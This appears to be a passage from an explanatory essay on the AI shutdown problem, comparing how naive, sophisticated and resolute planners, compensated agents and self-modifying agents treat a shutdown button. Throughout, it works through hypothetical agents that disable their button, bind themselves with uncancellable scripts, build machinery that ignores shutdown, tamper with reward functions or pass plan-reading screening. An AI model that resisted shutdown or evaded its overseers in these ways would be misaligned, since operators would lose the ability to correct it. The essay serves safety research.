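A naive agent prepares at timestep 1, expecting to finish, but gives up at timestep 2. The operators then shut it down, and it has lost 1 without gaining anything. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would give up, so it expects that preparing would only lose it 1, and it never starts. A resolute agent prepares, finds at timestep 2 that it would rather give up, and disables the button anyway. At timestep 1, all three prefer accepting a loss to keep running over shutting down, as the Third Theorem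 would lead us to expect, but only the resolute agent ends up on the trajectory it preferred.

The three agents behave differently only when *r*, the reward for still running at timestep 3, is between 8 and 12. The plan is attractive at timestep 1 if −1 + ½(*r* − 6) is above 0, which means that *r* is above 8. Disabling the button is still attractive at timestep 2 if −6 + ½*r* is above 0, which means that *r* is above 12. None of the agents starts the plan if *r* is below 8, and all of them disable the button if *r* is above 12, so present bias protects the button only when the reward is moderate.

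It also matters which step is harder. Suppose preparing has a payoff of −6 and disabling has a payoff of −1, with a reward of 10 as before. At timestep 1 the plan is worth −6 + ½ × 9 = −1.5, so no agent starts. But if an agent finds the preparation already done, perhaps because someone left an account open, disabling the button is worth −1 + ½ × 10 = +4, and a naive or sophisticated agent will do it. Operators who can choose where to put an obstacle would do better to put it at the last step, where a present-biased agent counts it in full. A resolute agent that planned to get past the obstacle will still do so.

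An agent that has prepared and then does nothing may also just be waiting. Suppose the operators have scheduled a shutdown for Friday, and running past then is worth 14 to the agent. Disabling the button on any earlier day loses it 6, and it gives future gains and losses half weight. On Wednesday, acting at once is worth −6 + ½ × 14 = +1, but acting on Thursday is worth ½ × (−6 + 14) = +4, so the agent waits. Thursday is its last chance, and acting is then worth +1, compared with 0 for not acting, so both naive and sophisticated agents disable the button that day. The operators could therefore infer very little from several days of inaction.

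### Impatience as a safety measure

After proving the Third Theorem, Thornley suggests training agents to be impatient, for example by rewarding them more for facts they discover early than for facts they discover late. He calls this promising but notes that any impatience will reduce either an agent's usefulness or its shutdownability. Even a minimally patient agent will in some cases accept a loss to manipulate its button, and it will be minimally useful at best. Thornley thinks the approach depends on whether humans can ensure that manipulation always involves a greater loss than the agent will accept.

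In the example above, the kind of impatience matters too. Discounting in reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by the same factor for each timestep of delay, and Strotz showed that this kind of impatience is stable. With a factor of 0.8, the plan to disable the button is worth −1 − 4.8 + 6.4 = +0.6 at timestep 1, and the second step is worth −6 + 8 = +2 when it comes, so naive, sophisticated and resolute agents all carry out the scheme. With a factor of 0.5, the plan is worth −1 − 3 + 2.5 = −1.5, and none of them starts it. A designer who relies on constant discounting can therefore ignore the planning model, but has to make the agent impatient enough to reject the scheme at the start.

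With present bias, even an agent that likes the scheme may fail to carry it out. This makes the agent safer, but it can also stop useful projects, even though an agent that halves all later utilities still cares about the distant future as much as about the next timestep. The utilities −1, −6 and +10 could equally describe a project in which the agent collects data, spends a tedious week cleaning it and then gets its result. A naive agent will collect the data and stop, a sophisticated one won't begin, and a resolute one will finish the project but will also finish disabling its button. This is another form of Thornley's trade-off, because whatever helps the agent carry out long and useful plans also helps it carry out dangerous ones.

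Operators might reduce this problem by rewarding the intermediate steps of work they approve of. An extra 2 at timestep 2 makes cleaning the data worth −6 + 2 + 5 = +1, so a sophisticated agent will start the project and finish it. Disabling the button would not earn the extra 2. This approach is inferred from the example and has not been tested, and it works only if the operators can tell the steps of useful work from the steps of a scheme. It also does not deter the agent from schemes that offer it more than 12.

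### Paying for a binding device

At timestep 1, the sophisticated agent likes the plan to disable its button as much as the resolute agent does. The only reason it doesn't start is that it can't rely on itself to finish. A device that forced it to finish would raise the value of preparing from −1 to +1. Since doing nothing is worth 0, the agent would give up as much as 1 unit of value at timestep 1 for such a device. If it could take the loss later, it would accept a loss of up to 2, because it halves later losses.

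A software agent might bind itself, as Ulysses did with a rope, by writing a script that runs on a timer and that it can't cancel, handing the job to another agent, or arranging to lose more than 1 if it backs out. With the script, the agent makes its last decision about the button at timestep 1, before anything has happened to the button. Operators who watch only for the act of disabling the button could therefore be too late to influence the agent's choice. Restrictions on scheduling and delegation should hold back a sophisticated agent more than a resolute one, which can carry out the plan without binding itself.

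The device also has to withstand the agent's attempts to undo it. By timestep 2, the agent would rather stop and would give up as much as 1 to get out of the arrangement, so a script that it can delete at a loss of 0.5 doesn't bind it.

The device would improve a naive agent's result from −1 to +1, judged by the agent's preferences at timestep 1. But the agent would give up nothing to get the device, because it already expects to finish without one. If an agent asks for a binding device, that is therefore some evidence that it foresees its own changes of mind. It isn't evidence that the agent is safe, since that depends on what the agent wants to bind itself to.

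In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) treats binding as an extra option on the decision tree. For example, Odysseus can sail past the Sirens either tied to the mast or untied. If the tree has no such option, or if the option costs too much (more than 1, for the sophisticated agent at timestep 1), the agent has to choose as if binding didn't exist.

### Binding that protects the button

Suppose operators deploy an agent only if they predict that it won't disable its shutdown button, and their predictions are always correct. The agent values not being deployed at 0, working with the button intact at 6, and working with the button disabled at 10. It doesn't discount the future, and its preferences never change.

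Once it is at work, the agent would rather disable the button. A sophisticated agent knows this, and so do the operators, so they don't deploy it. It would gladly promise to leave the button alone, but it has no way to ensure that it would keep the promise. A naive agent plans to leave the button alone and sincerely reports this plan, but the operators predict that it will change its mind, so they don't deploy it either. A resolute agent adopts the same plan, and the operators predict that it will keep to it. They deploy it, and it gets 6. As in the case where operators could foresee which job an agent would take, the planning models give different results because the chance of deployment depends on what the agent will do afterwards.

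The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case, now known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A man whose car has broken down in the desert offers a passing driver a reward for taking him home. He can't pay until he gets there, and by then he will have nothing to gain from paying. He can't deceive anyone, so the driver can tell whether he will pay. She leaves him in the desert if he always does what is best for him at the time, but if he keeps to his plans, he gets home and pays.

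A sophisticated agent could solve the problem with a lock on its button, and would give up as much as 6 units of value to have one. Once it started work, however, it would give up as much as 4 to break the lock, because a disabled button is worth 10 to it and an intact one 6. The lock therefore protects the button only if breaking it would take more than 4 from the agent. Operators who could build such a lock could fit it to any agent with these preferences, whatever its planning model, so the main thing they gain from sophistication is the agent's cooperation in installing it. Even this gain depends on how well they can inspect the lock, because if they are easy to fool, the agent will prefer one that looks sound but that it can open easily.

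Real operators make mistakes, so suppose they predict correctly with probability *a*, whether or not the agent will disable its button. An agent that will leave its button alone then has an expected value of 6*a*, and one that will disable it has 10(1 − *a*), so the safe plan is better only if *a* is above 0.625. At 0.6, the safe plan is worth 3.6 and the dangerous plan 4, so a resolute agent would plan to disable its button and do so. If a disabled button were worth 54 instead of 10, the operators would have to be right more than 90 per cent of the time. Resoluteness therefore makes this agent safe only if the operators predict accurately enough, given how much the agent would gain from a disabled button. A sophisticated agent without a lock will disable its button whenever it can, and operators who are right 90 per cent of the time will deploy one such agent in ten.

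The basis of the operators' prediction also matters. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the billionaire pays for the intention to drink the toxin and never checks whether anyone drinks it. A naive person does best here. She sincerely plans at midnight to drink, collects the million in the morning, and pours the toxin away in the afternoon. Operators who read only an agent's present plans are in the billionaire's position. The table compares this kind of test with a correct prediction of behaviour.

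| Planner | Operators correctly predict its behaviour | Operators only read its present plan |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Stays out of use (0) | Works and disables the button (10) |
| Sophisticated, without a lock | Stays out of use (0) | Stays out of use (0) |
| Sophisticated, with an effective lock costing 2 | Works and leaves the button alone (4) | Works and leaves the button alone (4) |
| Resolute | Works and leaves the button alone (6) | Works and leaves the button alone (6) |

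Operators who screen agents by reading their plans will reject the sophisticated agent, which takes into account what it would actually do later, and accept the naive one, which does not. Better tools for reading an agent's intentions would not fix this, because the naive agent really does have the intention that the operators find.

### The case for and against resoluteness

The resolute agent gets 6 because, once at work, it will do something it would rather not do. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier think this can be rational. They judge a way of choosing by how well agents who use it fare. On that test, the resolute agent beats the sophisticated one by 6 to 0, or by the price of the lock if a lock is available.

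Gauthier also offers the agent a reason to keep its plan when the time comes to act. As Gustafsson reports the argument, keeping a plan makes sense if the agent does better than it would have done by never adopting the plan. Once deployed, the agent can reason that leaving the button alone gives it 6, whereas without the plan it would have had 0. Gustafsson replies that this comparison is out of date, because staying out of use was an option only before deployment. The agent can now disable the button and get 10, so the plan no longer serves its ends.

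Kavka's puzzle also raises the question of whether an agent that foresees this could sincerely intend to leave the button alone. Defenders of resolute choice answer that if forming the intention is rational, so is acting on it, and the agent can therefore foresee a reason to leave the button alone after all. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, separates two arguments for this answer. One treats an intention as a promise to oneself, and the other is Gauthier's appeal to self-interest. Levy rejects both, the first because intending to do something does not amount to promising to do it.

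The difficulty seems smaller for software. A program can store the instruction to leave the button alone and execute it later, without anything we would need to call a sincere intention. Whether this counts as resolute *choice* depends on how the program works. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of what being resolute could involve and rejects all six as replies to money-pump arguments. These arguments aim to show that certain preferences are irrational because an agent with them would pay for something it could have kept for free.

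On the most direct account, the agent acts against its preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational because the agent's preferences should cover everything it cares about.

On two other accounts, adopting a plan changes the agent, either by making it want to follow the plan or by removing its ability to do anything else. Gustafsson objects that people who adopt a plan can evidently still abandon it, and feel that they can. This objection has little force against a program. His other objection applies better to machines. He argues that an agent that can change itself in this way has an additional option, which belongs on the decision tree and may have drawbacks. A resolute machine of this kind is therefore a sophisticated machine with a built-in binding device, which may have drawbacks or none. Gustafsson also argues that preferences an agent must replace to avoid exploitation still look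 irrational. That matters for his defence of money-pump arguments, but operators would have no reason to mind if the agent replaced its preference for disabling the button.

An agent might also care about sticking to its plans. McClennen calls this a second-order preference for steadfastness. Gustafsson, like Steele and Stefánsson, treats it as part of how the agent values outcomes. The outcome is then "leaving the button alone, as planned", which the agent might value at 11. Gustafsson grants that this would change the agent's choice but doubts that the preference is rational, because having decided to do something is not in itself a reason to do it.

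A well-known example from the economist Mark Machina seems to count against Gustafsson's view. A mother can give a treat to only one of her two children, Abigail or Benjamin, and she prefers tossing a coin to picking one herself. The coin favours Abigail. The mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat, although she was indifferent before the toss, so what might have happened earlier does seem to matter. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to her without one. By the same reasoning, disabling the button after promising the operators not to is a different outcome from disabling it after a private change of mind. An agent that cares about being honest with its operators would therefore have a reason to leave the button alone when the time came to act, even if it weren't resolute.

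The last of the six accounts is weaker. The agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This condition doesn't help the deployed agent, which prefers 10 to 6, but it matters for agents with preferential gaps.

Thornley, discussing agents with incomplete preferences, does not find the objections to resolute choice compelling, partly because we want to know what advanced artificial agents will actually do, not what rationality requires of them. This fits his wider project of "constructive decision theory", the study of how we want artificial agents to behave and how we can create agents that behave that way. If a resolute agent would leave its button alone and developers know how to build one, they can build it even if philosophers think it irrational.

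Gustafsson, in an online exchange with Thornley, answered that he didn't see why consequentialism should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. He uses "consequentialism" to mean the view that an agent should judge its options only by the parts of the decision tree it can still reach. Resolute agents violate it because they also consider the plan they made earlier.

The two positions are compatible. Gustafsson may be right about what an ideally rational agent would do, and Thornley may be right that this doesn't settle how a trained system will behave. The objections would matter to Thornley's question if capable agents tended to become more rational in Gustafsson's sense, for instance by noticing that a stored plan no longer serves their ends and dropping it. But in the deployment example, dropping such plans disadvantages the agent, because the operators then don't deploy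 it. It is not obvious which pressure would be stronger.

### When the agent made its plan, and with which preferences

The resolute agent in the deployment example is safe because it made its plan before deployment, when it still needed the operators' trust. If it first considers the button after it has started work, its best available plan is to disable the button, and it will carry out that plan. Resolute choice requires only that an agent keep the plans it has actually made. An agent with a stronger disposition could handle this case by acting on the plan it *would have* adopted before deployment if it had considered the button then. Writers on alignment who discuss updatelessness often have something like this in mind.

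In the present-bias example, a resolute agent is dangerous if it plans early. If it makes its plan at timestep 1, it values the scheme at +1 and goes on to disable the button. If it first considers disabling the button at timestep 2, with the preparation already done, it values doing so at −1, so it decides to leave the button alone and sticks to that decision.

Gauthier's test also comes out differently in the two examples, depending on which preferences the agent uses to apply it. By the present-biased agent's preferences at timestep 1, finishing the scheme is better than never having started. By its preferences at timestep 2, finishing is worse, even if the agent ignores the 1 it has already spent. An agent that kept its plans only when they passed the test by its preferences at the time of acting would abandon this scheme but still leave its button alone in the deployment example. It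 would be safe in both examples but not everywhere, since a plan to disable the button can also pass the test, as it does for the deployed agent whose operators are right only 60 per cent of the time.

Operators may also try to correct an agent between the steps of its plan. Suppose they retrain the present-biased agent after it has prepared, so that still running at timestep 3 is worth only 4 to it. Disabling the button is now worth −6 + ½ × 4 = −4. A naive agent leaves the button alone, as it would have without the retraining, and so does a sophisticated agent that someone had persuaded to prepare. A resolute agent whose plan made no allowance for retraining still disables the button, acting on preferences it no longer has. If it had planned to leave the button alone, sticking to that plan would have protected the button against retraining that went wrong.

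## Agents whose goal changes when the button is pressed

A shutdown button, like retraining, can change an agent's goal in the middle of a plan. Instead of cutting the power, pressing the button can replace the agent's goal with the goal of shutting itself down. Designers might prefer this because stopping safely can take skill. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an agent that has begun putting up a building when the signal arrives. If it immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

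Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents act alike if one utility function covers both their work and their shutdown. They can act differently if pressing the button replaces the agent's goal. In the example below, only the naive agent lets its operators shut it down.

### One utility function for both cases

In the model that Soares and colleagues use, the agent acts, makes an observation and acts again. The observation tells it whether the programmers have pressed the button, and the probability of a press depends only on the first action. The programmers have a normal utility function, *N*, which is their first attempt to specify what they want and may be wrong. They also have a shutdown utility function, *S*, which rewards the agent for shutting down. They want to combine the two into one function, *U*, that meets five conditions:

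1. If someone presses the button, *U* gives the agent a reason to shut down.
2. *U* gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. *U* gives it no reason to cause a press.
4. *U* gives it a reason to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises *N*.

Thornley's three clauses leave out the fourth condition. Thorstad also drops the third, because he does not assume it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

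The simplest combination scores outcomes by *N* if the button isn't pressed and by *S* if it is. Suppose an agent's work is worth 10 and there is a 0.5 chance of a press, which the agent can reduce to zero by disabling the button, which lowers its score by 1. If shutting down scores 0 on *S*, leaving the button alone is worth 5 and disabling it is worth 9. If shutting down scores 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15, but making sure of a press is worth 20. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent will do its work less well to make a press less likely if the score for shutting down is low enough, and to make a press more likely if that score is high enough. They warn that an agent that can't reach its button might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press it.

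In this example, a score of 10 removes both motives only while carrying on is also worth 10. If the agent wins a lottery and can do more with the money, it again has a reason to prevent a press, and if its prospects get worse, it has a reason to cause one.

Soares and colleagues define the agent's first action by working out its second action in advance, as a sophisticated agent would. They don't discuss other planning models, but these would give the same result, because the agent maximises *U* throughout and its preferences never change.

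### A press that overwrites the goal

Now suppose that the agent has only one goal at a time. It starts with the goal of doing its work, and a press replaces that goal with the goal of shutting down. Carrying on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0 according to the original goal. As before, the chance of a press is 0.5 and disabling the button reduces the value by 1. The press changes only the goal, so the agent is still physically able to work afterwards.

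The naive agent plans to leave the button alone and keep working whether or not someone presses it. It values this plan at 10 and disabling the button at 9, so it leaves the button alone. If someone presses the button, the agent chooses again based on its new goal and shuts down.

The sophisticated agent predicts that it would shut down if the button were pressed. It values leaving the button alone at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so it disables the button and gets 9.

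The resolute agent makes the same plan as the naive one and also leaves the button alone. When the button is pressed, its new goal favours shutting down, but it keeps working because that was its plan.

| Planner | Value of leaving the button | Value of disabling it | What it does | What happens after a press | Real expected value by the original goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10 | 9 | Leaves it | It shuts down | 5 |
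| Sophisticated | 5 | 9 | Disables it | No press gets through | 9 |
| Resolute | 10 | 9 | Leaves it | It keeps working | 10 |

Only the naive agent is shutdownable here, and only because it mispredicts what it will do after the button is pressed. It achieves its original goal least well of the three, but the operators installed the button because that goal might be mistaken. Here too, the resolute agent looks the same as the naive one until the button is pressed.

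The operators could design the button so that pressing it erases the agent's stored plans along with its goal. A resolute agent that didn't know this wouldn't disable the button and would shut down when it was pressed. A resolute agent that did know couldn't count on carrying out its plan, so it would have the same reason as the sophisticated agent to disable the button.

Sophisticated agents don't always resist this kind of button. If *p* is the probability of a press, leaving the button alone is worth 10(1 − *p*) to the agent and disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it only if *p* is above 0.1. An agent that puts the chance of a press at 0.05 leaves the button alone (9.5 against 9) and shuts down if the button is pressed. But it would disable the button if it learned that its operators were seriously thinking of pressing it, which is when they would most need it to work.

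### How the naive agent's mistake stops protecting the button

The naive agent leaves the button alone only if it is quite confident in its mistaken belief that it would keep working through a press. Let *q* be the probability it gives to this. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5 + 5*q*, which is more than the 9 from disabling it only if *q* is above 0.8. If disabling the button lost the agent 0.1 instead of 1, *q* would have to be above 0.98.

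Experience could easily reduce *q* that far. Suppose the operators hold shutdown drills and restart the agent after each one with its original goal and its memory intact. It starts out 95 per cent confident that it would work through a press, as if it had seen 20 presses and worked through 19 of them. After three drills in which it shuts down, its confidence is 19/23, or about 83 per cent, and it still leaves the button alone. After the fourth, its confidence is 19/24, or about 79 per cent, and it disables the button. Logs from other copies could have the same effect, as with the translator. (Some learning algorithms ignore interruptions, so experience would not correct them in this way.)

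The protection also disappears if pressing the button cuts the agent's power. The naive agent is wrong only about its own later choices, so it correctly predicts that it can't work without power. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5 to all three agents, and all three disable it.

Even a backup shutdown mechanism can cause this problem. Suppose a press overwrites the goal and also starts a timer, which cuts the power a minute later in case the agent is still running. The naive agent expects to be running when the timer ends and so to lose its power, so it disables the button. Without the timer, it would have left the button alone and shut itself down after a press. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) make a related point in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, where they say that a key part of reinforcement-learning methods for getting agents to accept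 human overrides is to treat the override as internal to the agent rather than imposed by the environment.

Soares and colleagues want a system that never has an incentive to resist its programmers, not one that has the incentive but can't act on it. The naive agent meets this standard only while it stays misinformed. Its operators would have to prevent it from learning how its button works, which seems hard with an agent capable enough to need one.

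### Paying the agent back for a press

Utility indifference is meant to produce the same behaviour in an agent with accurate beliefs. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI whose motives its makers don't fully understand, and a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against them. A capable AI would first take control of the detonator. But if it valued being blown up as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so, and the detonator would still work.

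Armstrong gets this result by adjusting the AI's utility function *u*. Let *X* be a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that triggers the explosives if it comes out as 1 and not if it comes out as 0. For any history up to that event, let *U*(1) be the utility the AI can expect if the result is 1, and *U*(0) the utility it can expect if the result is 0. In worlds where the result is 1, Armstrong replaces *u* with

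*u* − *U*(1) + *U*(0).

Both results now have the same expected utility, so the AI's decisions before the event don't depend on the probability of an explosion.

Soares and colleagues apply the idea to their shutdown model. They keep *N* for the case without a press and use *S* plus a compensation term for the case with one. For each first action, the compensation is

(expected *N* if there is no press) − (expected *S* if there is a press).

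The first part gives the agent what it would have got by carrying on, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The second part takes away what the agent expects to get from *S*, so it has no reason to cause a press. After a press, no second action can change the compensation, so the agent does what *S* ranks highest, which is to shut down.

We can apply this to the agent whose work is worth 10 and whose score for shutting down is 0. If it leaves the button alone, its compensation for a press is 10 − 0 = 10, so it gets 10 whether or not the button is pressed. If it disables the button, it gets 9. It therefore leaves the button alone, as the naive agent did, but it correctly predicts that it will shut down after a press. Because the compensated utility function doesn't change, all three planning models give this result, and the operators can tell the agent the truth about its button.

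The agent's beliefs are accurate, but before a press it acts as if no press will come. With the compensation added, its expected utility after a press equals its expected *N* without one. If *p* is the probability of a press and *V* is the expected value of *N* given no press, the value of a first action is

*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *V* = *V*.

The probability of a press does not affect the agent's first action. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent chooses this action exactly as an agent maximising *N* would if it believed that no one would press the button.

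*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves a similar equivalence. An agent that regards an event as impossible behaves like one that considers the event possible but gets the same fixed reward whenever it happens. Someone who is certain that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds, and so will someone who has nothing at stake if it lands heads. The theorem covers only events whose probability the agent can't affect, and an agent can usually affect the probability that its shutdown button is pressed.

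They also use compensation to move an agent from one goal to another. In their example, a robot at a concert first gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, then works at the bar, where it gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Humans check the age of only one guest in a hundred. A robot that maximises the total reward from both jobs gives everyone a wristband, because this earns it an average of 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it judges by looks. Compensating the robot when it changes jobs removes its incentive to prepare for the bar while it is at the door. It then gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, and later serves anyone wearing one.

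### What the compensated agent neglects

An agent that acts as if no press will come accepts terrible bets. Suppose a bet pays it 0.01 if there is no press and takes 100 if there is one. The compensated agent counts only the case without a press, so the bet raises its value from 10 to 10.01, and it accepts. The naive agent from the earlier example refuses because it believes a press is as likely as not and expects to still care about the 100 afterwards.

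The agent may also use its button to avoid bad news. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so by the agent's calculation building the arm is worth 10. The agent acts as if committing to press the button after bad luck prevented the bad luck. By the same logic, it would remove a device that pressed the button after good news. It therefore has reasons both to cause and to prevent presses, even though it is indifferent to a press as such.

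The naive agent would not build the arm. It expects tails to be worth nothing to it whether or not someone presses the button, so the arm would gain it nothing. In the simple case, the naive agent and the compensated agent both leave the button alone, but the compensated agent ignores the possibility of a press, while the naive agent takes it into account and is wrong only about what it will do next.

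Soares and colleagues suggest that a different kind of conditional reasoning might solve this problem. They are less sure how to solve another, which is that compensation gives the agent no reason to build machines that obey the button. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery. Writing it so that the machinery halts after a press takes a little longer, which lowers the value of the agent's work from 10 to 9.99. *S* assigns 0 to a complete shutdown and −1,000 to one that leaves the machinery running.

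- With obedient software, the compensation is 9.99 − 0, and the agent gets 9.99 after a press.
- With disobedient software, the compensation is 10 + 1,000, and the agent gets −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 after a press.

The agent writes the disobedient software because the compensation fully offsets the penalty. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so however small the gain and however large the penalty. The agent would also give up nothing to repair a broken button. They report that Armstrong's alternative version, in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), avoids the problem with successors but still leads the agent to take bad gambles.

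The naive agent does even worse with the machinery, because it expects to keep working after the button is pressed and halted machinery would get in its way. If the machinery accounts for 4 of the 10 units of value in its work, machinery that stops when the button is pressed loses the agent 0.5 × 4 = 2 units in expectation, so it would give up as much as 2 units to build machinery that ignores the button. A sophisticated agent that couldn't disable its own button would have a similar motive, because the machinery could keep serving the old goal after the agent had shut down.

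The point at which the designers calculate the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a version that gives the agent what it would expect to receive once it is already in the state where someone has pressed the button. The agent can then still have a reason to avoid that state or remove the button. In the paper's example, avoiding the button would leave the agent slightly worse off than accepting it, so the agent lets its operators shut it down. But if the agent found a use for the button's hardware that left it slightly better off, it would dismantle the button.

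The compensation may not last either. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting its compensation term, so it has no incentive to keep the term. They suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the reward from the second goal, which should make the arrangement more stable.

### Compensation that changes over time

The model has only one press and two actions. A real agent's prospects change as it works, so its designers would have to keep recalculating the compensation. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes two ways of doing this and a problem with each. If the agent's utility function includes the later recalculations, the agent doesn't mind doing things that would make its shutdown go badly, because it expects more compensation, as with the heavy machinery. If the utility function doesn't include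 them, the agent is dynamically inconsistent, because it will not approve of its later selves using different compensation.

The planning models therefore matter again in the second case. Suppose an agent will learn at noon whether its work is worth 50 or 10, with equal chances, and its operators will press the button at one o'clock with probability 0.5. At nine, the work is worth 30 on average, so the designers set the value of a press at 30. At noon, they reset it to 50 or 10 to match what the agent learns.

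At noon, the agent won't care whether anyone presses the button. But at nine, it still values a press at 30. It would like its later self to press the button after bad news, to get 30 instead of 10, and to block the button after good news, to get 50 instead of 30. If interfering at noon reduces the payoff by 1, this plan is worth ½ × 50 + ½ × 30 − 1 = 39, compared with 30 for leaving the button alone.

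A naive agent adopts the plan at nine and drops it at noon, when it would lose 1 by interfering and gain nothing. A resolute agent carries the plan out. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would drop the plan, so at nine it looks for a binding device, perhaps a script that reads the news and works the button automatically. It would give up as much as 10 for such a device. The naive agent is again the only one that leaves its operators in control, but this time accurate self-knowledge would change its behaviour only if it came at nine, because by noon the agent has no reason to interfere.

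### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

The closest published counterparts to these planners come from research on agents that can change their own code. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent whose every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next timestep. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The paper compares three ways such an agent could value its actions.

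| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it assumes for its future actions | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present or its later policy | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | The policy it will really have then | Avoids harmful changes |

The theorem for hedonistic agents shows that they do best by giving themselves a utility function that assigns the maximum score to everything. For example, a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface could use it to set its utility permanently to 1, and would then have no reason to play well. The danger is that such an agent might then care only about surviving to enjoy its score.

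An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that take the same actions in the world but change the agent in different ways. It therefore has no reason either to make or to avoid changes to itself, and it may damage itself by accident.

If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. Installing a worse policy would lower the value of the action that installs it, so the agent doesn't take that action. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement won't change itself at all. The later theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. The theorems about ignorant agents and realistic agents both assume that the agent's utility functions don't depend on the changes themselves.

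In the button example, the ignorant agent does the same calculation as the naive one. It judges the future by its present goal and assumes that its present policy will choose its later actions, so it values leaving the button alone at 10 and disabling it at 9. The realistic agent does the same calculation as the sophisticated one and values the same two options at 5 and 9. Everitt and colleagues themselves connect this to shutdown, noting that a realistic agent will resist if its designers want to correct its utility function.

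However, "ignorant" differs slightly from "naive". A naive agent, as we have described it, has a false belief about its later choices, which drills or logs can correct. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could have an accurate model of self-modification and still maximise the ignorant value function. It could predict that it would shut down after a press and still choose as if it would carry on. Four shutdown drills would then change its prediction but not its behaviour. So the argument that experience makes a naive agent unsafe applies only when its naivety is a mistaken belief, not when designers have built it into how the agent values its actions. A power cut would still give either kind of agent a reason to disable the button, because it changes what the agent can do.

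A "realistic" agent is closer to a "sophisticated" one, but the theorem covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, which a realistic agent can decline to make. When someone else can change its goal, it has to act to prevent this, and in the button example it gives up 1 unit of utility to do so. An agent that can choose its next policy can also bind itself with every action without giving up utility, which most sophisticated agents can't do. No separate type of agent corresponds to the resolute agent.

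The hedonistic agent scores each outcome by the goal it will have at the time. It doesn't correspond to any of the planning models, because it is distinguished by how it judges the future, not by how it predicts its own choices. The simplest combination of *N* and *S* scores outcomes the same way and has the same problem. If shutting down scores 20 under the new goal, the hedonistic agent tries to get someone to press its button, and if it scores 0, the agent disables the button.

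*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) extends the comparison to goal changes that come from a user. It uses "TI-considering" (TI stands for time-inconsistency) for the realistic agent, which takes into account that its later selves may have different goals. A "TI-ignoring" agent chooses as if it controlled all its future actions and its goal would never change.

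One test of the idea uses a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent passes the user, who corrects the function. The agent can also alter the function by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that plans optimally changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects them all. A TI-considering agent walks around the user and gathers rocks. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't try to avoid the user, so its reward function is corrected and it gathers diamonds.

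The result for TI-ignoring agents requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. A press that cuts the power, either immediately or through a timer, breaks this condition. The condition also fails if other people can see the agent's goal and respond to it, and the agent may then want to change its goal to persuade them that it will cooperate. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues don't recommend one type of agent for every purpose. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function against accidents, while a TI-ignoring agent lets the user correct it, and designers have to decide which they need more.

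## Deferring to a human whose decision carries information

The compensated agent leaves its button alone because it is indifferent to whether the button is pressed. An agent could also have a positive reason to do so. Suppose it wants whatever is best for its operators but isn't sure what that is, and the operators know better than it does. Their decision to stop it is then evidence that carrying on would be a mistake, so it does better by letting them decide.

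### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model this as a game between one agent and one human. The agent is considering an action. The human knows how good the action would be for her, but the agent doesn't. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action to her and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

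Suppose the agent thinks that its action is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its options then have these values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the agent than acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be good or bad. They compare this result to a well-known theorem that free information never makes an expected-utility agent worse off on average.

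The result depends on a link between the human's decision and the value of the action. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth −1, and the agent would switch itself off instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random button press to a lightning strike, from which the agent learns nothing about its action.

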